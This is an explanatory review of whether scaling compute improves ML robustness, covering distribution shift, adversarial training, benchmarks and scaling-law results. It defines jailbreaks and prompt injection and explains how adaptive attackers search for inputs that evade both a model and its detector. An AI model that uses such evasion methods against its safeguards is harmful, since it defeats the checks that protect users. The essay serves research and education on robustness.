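# Does more compute make AI systems robust enough to be reliably safe?

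## What is the claim, and what would "reliably safe" require?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. An algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data, and the finished system then handles inputs it wasn't trained on. It works well when those inputs resemble the training data, less well when they don't, and worse still when someone has designed them to make it err. Robustness means continuing to work well on both of these harder kinds of input.

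Many capabilities of such systems have improved with compute, the amount of calculation used to build and run them. Some researchers expect robustness to improve too, and expect detectors to catch the unusual inputs that still cause failures. Others think deliberate attacks and extremely unfamiliar inputs will remain hard to handle at any scale anyone can afford.

### Noisy speech and reworded spam

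Speech recognition gives an everyday example of the first weakness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that performed very poorly on noisy speech and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets in use. Noise is a covariate shift because the inputs sound different but the right answers have not changed. The paper also includes a hypothetical cleaning robot that meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. That is a semantic shift, in which the input is of a kind the system was never trained on.

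A spammer exploits the second weakness by rewording a message, adding innocent words until the filter lets it through, even though any human reader can see that it is still spam. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary designs to force a system into error. For language models, these include jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

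Spammers look for the inputs that a system handles worst, whereas the traffic noise that a speech recogniser encounters isn't chosen to make it fail. Much of the disagreement about compute stems from this difference.

The 2016 paper listed distribution shift as one of five practical problems behind accidents with AI. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to often perform well on new inputs, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They also wanted statistical assurances about how often failures would happen. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) returned to the problem and included both rare events and attackers under robustness. For example, a car should recognize a real stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, but ignore one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic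 officer's hand. Models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed on such cases, so Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that massive datasets were not enough. The concern continues in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey that matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems.

### What researchers measure

No system withstands an attacker who can do anything, so any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For images, the usual rule is that the attacker may change each pixel by only a small amount. For language models, there is rarely such a limit, and the attacker may write anything. Carlini and colleagues also insist on assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. They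 consider tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail on a new one for accidental reasons.

Two common scores are robust accuracy and attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, mention an image classifier with 83.9% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 71% under attack. A stronger attack could lower the 71%, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, define attack success rate as the share of examples a model got right before the attack that it then gets wrong. For the image classifier, that is about 15%. Excluding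 earlier mistakes helps distinguish a model that is fragile under attack from one that is inaccurate even without an attack.

"Compute" can also refer to three different things. Training compute is used to build a model. It includes pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a huge general dataset, and sometimes adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model and train it on the results. Inference compute is used to produce one answer. Attack compute is used by an attacker to search for an input that breaks the model. The claim that "scale helps" may be true of one kind and false of another, and it means little unless the amount of attack compute is also specified.

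### Three claims in one

The optimistic view combines three claims: robustness rises with the defender's compute, the inputs that still cause errors can be detected, and robustness and detection together are enough for safety. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and different people argue for each.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI make the best-known recent case for the robustness claim. They let two 2024 reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, work for longer before answering. In many of their tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, even without adversarial training for these tasks. But their claim is about inference compute. They think that larger-scale pretraining has by itself brought limited gains in robustness, if any, and they quote a 2024 talk by Nicholas Carlini, who said of the whole field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years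 and got nowhere". They therefore reject the simplest form of the view, that bigger models will turn out robust as a by-product.

Research on vision models gives some support to the simple form of the claim. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a trend in which each tenfold increase in model size lowers the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. However, that average covers masks, noise and corrupted images, which are much milder than adaptive attacks.

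The main objection comes from Howe and colleagues, who found that without safety training, the larger language models they tested were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones. Adversarial training improved the defence, but attacks also improved when the attacker used more compute. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained more than the defender at every model size they studied. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might win in the long run. Either side of the debate can therefore cite the study, depending on how far one trusts the extrapolation.

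*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) makes the dispute precise by modelling the effort needed to hold a safety target as a·N^b, where N is model size and b is the scaling exponent. If the defender's budget grows in proportion to N, scaling helps when b is below 1, because safety takes up a shrinking share of the budget, and hurts when b is above 1. Canale reanalysed public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of small open models, and measured effort as compute used for defence. Canale estimated b at 0.60 for keeping the attack success rate below 10%, a target that a defence can meet while failing on almost one input in ten. A model ten times larger would then need about four times as much defence compute, but that would be a smaller share of the budget, so both sides of the dispute can correctly cite the result.

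The argument for the detection claim is that noticing trouble should be easier than avoiding it. Someone who reads no Finnish can still see that a letter is in a language they don't read. Amodei and colleagues argued more formally that even where a model has no hope of giving accurate answers, it may be possible to estimate its error rate, since the estimate only has to come out large. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do this for each input, by deciding whether it comes from a different source than the training data, so that the system can refuse it or pass it to a person. Boaz Barak, one of Zaremba's co-authors, goes further in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), where one of the six is "Detection is more important than prevention." His claim is about detection in general, which covers much more than spotting unfamiliar inputs.

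Hendrycks and colleagues considered detectors important but thought the existing ones were poor. In 2021, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag plain random noise as something new. A detector is also usually a trained system, so it shares the weaknesses it is meant to guard against. Amodei and colleagues had already warned that such safety checks may fail silently on unfamiliar data. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress. They point to a precedent in which newer attacks got past methods for detecting adversarial images.

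The same paper reports that some researchers reply that language models make the job easier in one respect. An image classifier must label all cats, and only cats, as "cat", whereas a language model must only avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so that no single output is forbidden.

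The remaining claim is that more compute is sufficient, and its defenders tend to think in terms of layered defences. Hendrycks and colleagues drew safety research as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that few hazards pass through all of them. Rando and colleagues describe companies that increasingly combine defences to make failure less likely. They grant that this protects users, but object that the combined defences become too opaque for outsiders to test, and that average behaviour has improved while worst-case behaviour barely has. Whether these objections are decisive depends on how much reliability one needs, and some arithmetic helps answer that.

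### How rare is rare enough?

Developers usually report an average error rate, the share of test inputs on which the system makes a mistake. This rate describes only inputs like those in the test, and it treats all errors as equal, so a mistaken film recommendation counts as much as a confident misdiagnosis that nobody thinks to check. Even if every input were typical and every failure serious, the rate would not account for how often people use the system.

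Let p be the chance of failure on one input, and suppose that failures are independent. The chance of getting through n inputs without any failure is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p, the chance of failure on each input, is one in a million, which would be an excellent score on any benchmark. Over one million inputs, the chance of no failures, (1 − p)^n, is about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. Over one billion inputs, the chance of no failures is about 1 in 10^434, so at least one is practically certain, and the expected number of failures, np, is 1,000.

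A billion inputs is a realistic figure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while safety evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion inputs down to 1%, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion. A test of a few thousand queries cannot distinguish that rate from one in a million, because a system with either rate will almost certainly pass without a failure. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example, in which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

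Some real inputs are riskier than others, so Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability of failure, p_i. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). For a given average risk, uneven risks can only raise this chance. Real failures are also not independent, since every copy of a model shares the same flaws and may go wrong on the same day for the same reason. This clustering changes when failures happen and perhaps how bad they are, but the expected count is still a thousand because it doesn't depend on independence.

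For many uses, a thousand failures in a billion inputs is acceptable, and a detector can reduce the number further. One that catches 99% of the failing inputs would miss only ten, though ten is still too many when a single failure would be catastrophic. If the detector also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs, operators will have ten million false alarms to handle, and Hendrycks and colleagues warned that operators who face too many alarms start to ignore them.

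### When somebody is looking for the failure

All of this assumed that inputs arrive without regard to whether they will cause a failure, but an attacker picks inputs to cause one. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, ordinary testing estimates the average loss (a measure of error) over inputs x. Robustness to attack depends on the average loss after replacing each x with the worst x′ that the threat model allows. A few hundred samples will often give a decent estimate of the first average. The second usually can't be calculated exactly, so researchers approximate it by attacking the system as hard as they can.

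A model's average failure rate can be far lower than its failure rate under attack. Suppose an attacker can add ten tokens, the word fragments that language models read, to the end of a request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible endings. If only one in a billion works, about 10^38 of them work. Guessing at random would take around a billion tries to find one, but attackers can use the model's responses, or its internals if they have access, to guide the search. Howe and colleagues found that attackers' success rises smoothly with the compute they use. An attacker who finds a working input can reuse it or share it with others. The model may then fail on close to 100% of those requests, while its average failure rate over all traffic hardly changes.

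The useful measure of robustness against an attacker is how much skill, time and compute it takes to find an input that works, compared with what the attacker stands to gain. More compute for the defender could help a great deal by making such inputs harder to find, even if some always remained. It could also fail to help, if attackers' ability to find them improved at the same pace.

An attacker's search also changes how much a detector helps. The detector cuts a thousand failures to ten if it misses one failing input in a hundred, whoever sends it. But an attacker who knows about the detector looks for inputs that get past both the model and the detector, and we can infer very little from the 99% detection rate about how hard those are to find.

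## Do larger models cope better when the world differs from their training data?

Most changes that a deployed system meets happen without anyone trying to cause errors. For example, a hospital switches to a different tissue stain, a conservation group puts a camera in a new forest, or fog rolls in. A fixed set of test images can therefore show how well a model copes with such changes, and researchers have run these tests on thousands of models.

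Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of 200 of the categories. Both are covariate shifts, because the images look different but their correct labels stay the same.

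Success on one kind of shift is a poor predictor of success on another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models that coped well with artificially damaged pictures often did no better on natural shifts, where the pictures are unaltered but come from a new source.

### Accuracy on the line

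Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, which differed from the training data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. Across 1,060 models tested on a remake of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region. For wildlife cameras in new places, it explained 88% among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among the rest.

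The line is straight only on a probit scale, which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy a, written Φ⁻¹(a), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The trend is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = m · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + c.

Suppose m is 0.7 and c is 0, as in one of the simulations by Miller and colleagues. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which converts back to 81.5%. Other models on the same line would score as follows.

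| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Ordinary error | Error under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 20% | 27.8% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 10% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 94.8% | 1% | 5.2% |
| 99.9% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

Models that are more accurate on ordinary tests are also consistently more accurate on data that differs from their training data, which supports the case for scaling. But raising accuracy on ordinary tests from 90% to 99.9% cuts errors there a hundredfold, while errors on the different data fall only twelvefold. As models improve, ordinary tests therefore understate their errors on different data by a larger factor.

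Making a model bigger, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line and left the line where it was. On these shifts, then, compute bought robustness only by buying ordinary accuracy. To measure anything beyond that, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness, the model's height above the line:

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy under shift that the line predicts. They imagine one model that scores 80% ordinarily and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. On the line in the table, the predictions are 72.2% and 81.5%, so the 80% model has an effective robustness of +2.8 points and the 90% model has −5.5. Anyone buying a system for the shifted conditions should still take the 90% model, which is one point better there. Effective robustness is useful for a different purpose, which is to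 tell whether a training method adds anything that higher accuracy wouldn't have brought anyway.

In 2020, very little helped image models cope with data that differed from their training data. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data, but even those gains were small. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, while the gain for one trained on 300 million pictures from Google was slightly negative.

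### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a line appears. In the model, two classes are two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, then pushes their centres in a random direction. They prove that, for any classifier with a flat boundary, the probit accuracies follow a line of slope α/γ, with departures that shrink as the number of input dimensions grows. In many dimensions, a random push is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction the classifier relies on, so it hardly lowers accuracy.

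The proof assumes that the shift is random. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the relationship can become highly non-linear, so results about natural shift don't carry over to deliberate attacks. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) shows that a line in two pieces fits the ImageNet results about equally well without the probit scale, and suggests that the good probit fit may be a coincidence.

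Under some natural shifts, a model's accuracy on data like its training data doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in slides of breast-cancer tissue and tested them on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides like those in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

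The line also fit poorly when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, explaining 44% of the variation. The simple model predicts a poor fit here because the noise has a different statistical structure from the pictures. When the researchers gave the noise the same structure as the pictures, the line explained 93% of the variation.

The line can also slope downward. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) documents cases where models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. Training favours any feature that predicts the answer in the training data, including spurious ones that fail elsewhere, and relying on those features sometimes raises ordinary accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious features can also make the relationship nonlinear, even on the probit scale.

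*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reproduces the reversal with handwritten digits whose colour partly predicts the right answer. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on shifted data fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The same happened with satellite images, but the two rose together again when training was stopped before the model had fitted every wrong label. Larger models can memorise wrong labels more easily, so this is one setting where extra compute might do harm.

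### What web-sized data changed

The first large jump above the line came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learns by matching 400 million pictures from the web to their captions. It can classify a photograph by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a banana", without training on ImageNet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that the gap between CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy under seven natural shifts was up to 75% smaller than that of standard ImageNet models.

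Much of this advantage was easy to lose. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's internal features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, about three years of progress in the field at the time. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and on ImageNet-R it fell by 4.7 points. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) later reported that models fine-tuned on ImageNet kept a significant amount of their robustness, though they lost some. Even before such training, CLIP was no more robust than the corresponding ImageNet models on ImageNet-C, according to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024).

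The 2025 trend of about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size, from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, rests on 36 vision models with up to 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and up to 22 billion training images. In full, the fit is

average attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters),

in percentage points. It gives 34% at 100 million parameters and 21% at a billion. It would reach zero at about 35 billion, so the trend has to flatten somewhere, and nobody should extend it far beyond the models tested.

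The fit is based on six types of test. Two are ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, two lay geometric masks over the picture, one pastes the object onto a new background, and one randomly changes the colours, contrast or brightness. The paper calls all six "attacks", but none searches for the change that breaks a particular model, and the paper leaves attacks that do so to future work. The fit is therefore evidence that larger models cope better with fixed changes, but it doesn't measure how they cope with optimised attacks on images.

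It also doesn't show that larger models have more effective robustness, because it doesn't adjust for their ordinary accuracy. Models on the line in the table above have no effective robustness, but their attack success rate would still fall from 9.7% at 80% accuracy to 4.2% at 99%. The 36 models also differ in many ways besides size. The best, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, about ten points below the trend for its size. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well.

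Whether size or data matters more seems to depend on the task. For the vision models, a tenfold increase in training images lowered attack success by only 0.5 points in a fit that also accounted for model size. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) studied search models that match queries to passages of text. Performance on unfamiliar kinds of text improved smoothly with both size and data, but it gained less from size and more from data than ordinary performance did. Their models had at most 87 million parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger ones.

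### Generalisation or coverage?

In the 2025 vision study, more training images reduced failures much faster on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. One likely reason is that the web contains many paintings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-R. A model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-R because it has seen similar images, without having become any better at handling unfamiliar kinds of images.

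Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, found that it correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test set. A very simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. CLIP's training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to address the underlying brittleness and instead relies on a huge dataset to cover everything, which they called "a naive assumption".

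Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how well CLIP recognises renditions when it is trained only on photographs. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to sort about 200 million web images. At least 7.9% of these, roughly 16 million, were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the whole collection. The photographs-only model scored 39.7% on photographs and 17.8% on renditions, while the other scored 37.0% and 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.8%.

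Earlier checks missed this because they looked only for copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues found few copies in CLIP's training data, and the copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But removing every copy of a particular sketch of a fox still leaves millions of other sketches in the training data.

The handicap also didn't shrink with scale. Models trained only on photographs were about 0.4 times as accurate on renditions as models trained on mixed data, whether the training set held 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same at larger sizes. That is plausible, but the largest training sets in the 2025 vision study were nearly 400 times bigger than theirs. Their result also casts doubt on only part of CLIP's success, since the photographs-only model lost no accuracy on new kinds of photograph. Photographs even helped a little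 with renditions, as models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score.

A smaller experiment gives an idea of how much models gain from training data that covers the test conditions and how much from generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model whose training data also included sketches of the tested categories scored 44.3%. Diversity without sketches therefore gave about two fifths of the total improvement.

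Even this partial generalisation was uneven. No mixture of other styles helped much with doodles, apparently because the models' internal features for doodles overlapped little with those for other styles. Adding sketches of only some categories to the training data made models slightly worse at recognising sketches of the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the models learned a shortcut, classifying every sketch as one of the categories that had sketches in training.

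Researchers still use the old tests on models trained on web data. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists ImageNet-R and a set of sketches as out-of-distribution tests. These images differ from those in ImageNet, but CLIP may score well on them only because its training data included many drawings.

### Extreme shift

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to avoid the problem by inventing distortions too odd to be common even on the web. One rebuilds the picture from tiles of other pictures, and another redraws it as short, bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. The best model averaged 67.5%, the best person 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. ResNet-50, a much older and smaller design trained only on ImageNet, scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from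 2024 that their makers have since replaced, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

These results are hard to explain by coverage alone, and they suggest that scale can matter more under unfamiliar conditions than ordinary tests show. Of two CLIP models trained on the same web collection, the larger scored 3 points higher on ImageNet and 21 points higher on the new distortions. However, some of this skill may be unsafe to rely on, because certain models still named an object when stickers covered almost all of it, probably by using bits of the background.

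Accuracy fell sharply at the strongest settings. The larger of the two CLIP models dropped from 80% on the mildest version of the vertical lines to 19% on the strongest, and from 89% to 15% on the mosaic. This was partly by design, because Li and colleagues chose a top setting at which either people or a mid-sized model would be guessing. But the pictures still held enough information for much higher accuracy. The best person beat every model on the strongest vertical lines, and after extra training on the distortions, the same CLIP model reached 90% on those lines and 48% on the strongest mosaic. The researchers could do this training only because they already knew which distortions the model would face.

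## How much does compute buy against small changes to images?

The distortions in LAION-C are the same for every model, but an attacker can study the finished model before choosing how to change an image. Researchers usually study a narrow form of this problem, in which the attacker may alter every pixel, but only by an amount people would barely notice. This strict limit makes defences easy to compare, so researchers have years of measurements of how much compute helps.

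Researchers usually test defences against small changes on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker also knows everything about the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of the pictures correctly when they are unaltered and none correctly when they are attacked.

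### Training a model on attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, whose goal is to find

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a picture, y is its correct label, and f_θ is a model with parameters θ. The attacker adds the change δ, and L is the loss, which is high when the model is badly wrong. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each entry of δ must lie between −8/255 and 8/255. The inner part of the formula, the maximum, finds the most damaging permitted change to each picture. The outer part, the minimum, adjusts the parameters so that the model does as well as possible on those damaged pictures.

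Nobody can find the exact maximum for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. They start from a small random change to the picture, then calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the model more wrong. They move every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, and if a value's total change exceeds the 8/255 limit, they pull it back to the limit. They typically repeat this ten times, so a value can move by up to 20/255, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255.

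All this makes training take much more compute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one picture. An ordinary training step takes about three: one to get the model's answer, and the equivalent of two to work out how to adjust the parameters. An attack step takes about two, so ten steps take 20. One more pass gets the model's answer on the unaltered picture, which the attack uses for comparison. The final adjustment takes about six, because the training method uses both versions of the picture. The total is 27, nine times as many as an ordinary step.

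### Defences that only seemed to work

For years, many defences scored well because the tests were weak. Some made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool, so PGD failed where other attacks would have succeeded.

AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was a response to this problem. Two of the attacks are improved versions of PGD, and a third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth tries random changes without using gradients, so hiding the gradient doesn't protect against it. None of them needs tuning for a particular defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports tests on more than 50 models from 35 published defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points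 lower in 13 of 49 cases, and more than 30 points lower in eight.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced the leaderboard, which tests each defence with AutoAttack and adds results from outside researchers who design attacks for particular defences. The leaderboard ranks defences by the lowest robust accuracy found by any of these tests. One defence on the list correctly classifies 91.03% of unaltered pictures but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

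Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A 2024 method called MeanSparse modified the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the original model. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench shows MeanSparse raising the best model's score from 42.67% to 44.78%, then the adapted attack lowering it to 42.25%. A gain of a point or two can therefore come from a weakness in the test. Even a solid score is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas a certificate proves that no permitted change to an image can fool the model.

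Thorough testing also needs a lot of compute. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoAttack took about 5.4 hours to test one large model on 1,000 pictures, or about 19 seconds per picture. The paper argues that robustness shouldn't be equated with accuracy under any one attack, since the score depends on the attack and on how large a change it may make.

### What ten times the compute buys

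Between 2018 and 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71%. Many of the leading models were very large and came from industrial labs with big budgets. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how much further this accuracy could rise with more compute.

They trained 320 models with between 36 and 266 million parameters. They also varied the training method, the length of training and the number of attack steps, and gave some models a million synthetic pictures in addition to the real ones. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, kept the best model in each, and fitted the curve

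accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01,

where FLOPs measures the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model with 70% robust accuracy would rise to about 71.6%, and a hundred times the compute would take it to 73.3%.

These figures are rough because an exponent rounded to 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. Ten times the compute could therefore raise 70% to anything from 70.8% to 72.5%. Longer extrapolations are almost meaningless because going from 70% to 80% would take about 7,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.015 and about 400 billion times with an exponent of 0.005.

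The study's best model scored 60.14%, about 11 points below the record at the time. When Debenedetti and colleagues copied a setup with a published score of 63.58%, they got 59.92%, and they suspect that such methods depend on small details of the training. Models trained with synthetic images also gained much more from extra compute than models trained without them, so a study with far more synthetic data might find a steeper trend.

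Bartoldson and colleagues carried out such a study, with 238 training runs. They used models with 6 to 316 million parameters and training sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from image generators set to different levels of quality, which the researchers measured by how closely the results resembled real CIFAR-10 pictures. They then fitted the loss under attack as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

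where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. For perfect synthetic pictures, the fit gives E = 0.48. A second fit converts loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. With unlimited compute and perfect data, robust accuracy would therefore level off at 1.2575 − 0.36, or about 90%.

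Compute in this setup is about 7,822·N·D operations. The fitted formula implies the following robust accuracies if each budget is split optimally between model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | With the best synthetic pictures in the study | With perfect synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^22 | 76% | 81% |
| 10^24 | 79% | 84% |
| 10^26 | 81% | 87% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
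| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

These accuracies were measured under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to give scores about a point higher than AutoAttack. Each tenfold increase in compute closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the first increase adds two or three points and later ones add less than one. At the smallest budget in the table, perfect images would raise accuracy about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

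Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on images with small changes would take about 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited perfect data. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need around 3,000 years to do that much computation. Their own best model used a little over 10^21 FLOPs.

The formula worked well when tested within its range. The researchers used it to choose model sizes, and found that the previous record-holding model had been too large for the amount of compute used to train it. With the same compute, a model less than a third of the size scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the old one. Their largest model, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%. Some of the slow progress before 2024 therefore came from using compute inefficiently.

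The 90% ceiling and the 10^30 estimate are much less certain, because no model came close to a loss of 0.48. A more flexible version of the formula gives E = 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. All the models also used the same basic design, WideResNet, and the same training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient algorithms and better designs. Their estimate applies only if nobody finds any.

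### When the picture no longer fits its label

The 90% ceiling is close to what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate people would score on the same altered pictures, even though these show familiar things like cats and trucks. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled those altered pictures and got about 64% right on average, about 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming that they would also have been right about the 7,371 pictures that the model got right, their average over the whole set would be 90.46%.

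The main reason is that some altered pictures no longer match their labels. The pictures are so small that changes of 3% can add the features of a bird, a deer or a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues treated a picture as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model) gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, such as seeing a dog where the label was "horse". The rest showed no clear object.

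The standard score counts the model's answers on these pictures as errors, even when people give the same answers. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the best model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. It also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points.

To score 100%, a model would have to answer "horse" when everyone sees a dog, so the lack of a model close to 100% doesn't by itself show that the problem is unsolved. It is still unsolved for safety purposes, because an attacker can fool the model on about a fifth of the valid pictures. Even a perfect score on those would only cover changes within the 8/255 limit.

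The human figure is uncertain because it rests on three raters, all from the team that ran the study, and because the attacks were designed to fool the model. Attacks designed to fool the raters might have lowered their accuracy further. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck, because the number of invalid pictures depends on which model AutoAttack is attacking. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on robust models fool people more often than attacks on ordinary models do. They point out that more robust models are therefore also better tools for making pictures that mislead people.

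### Newer models and larger pictures

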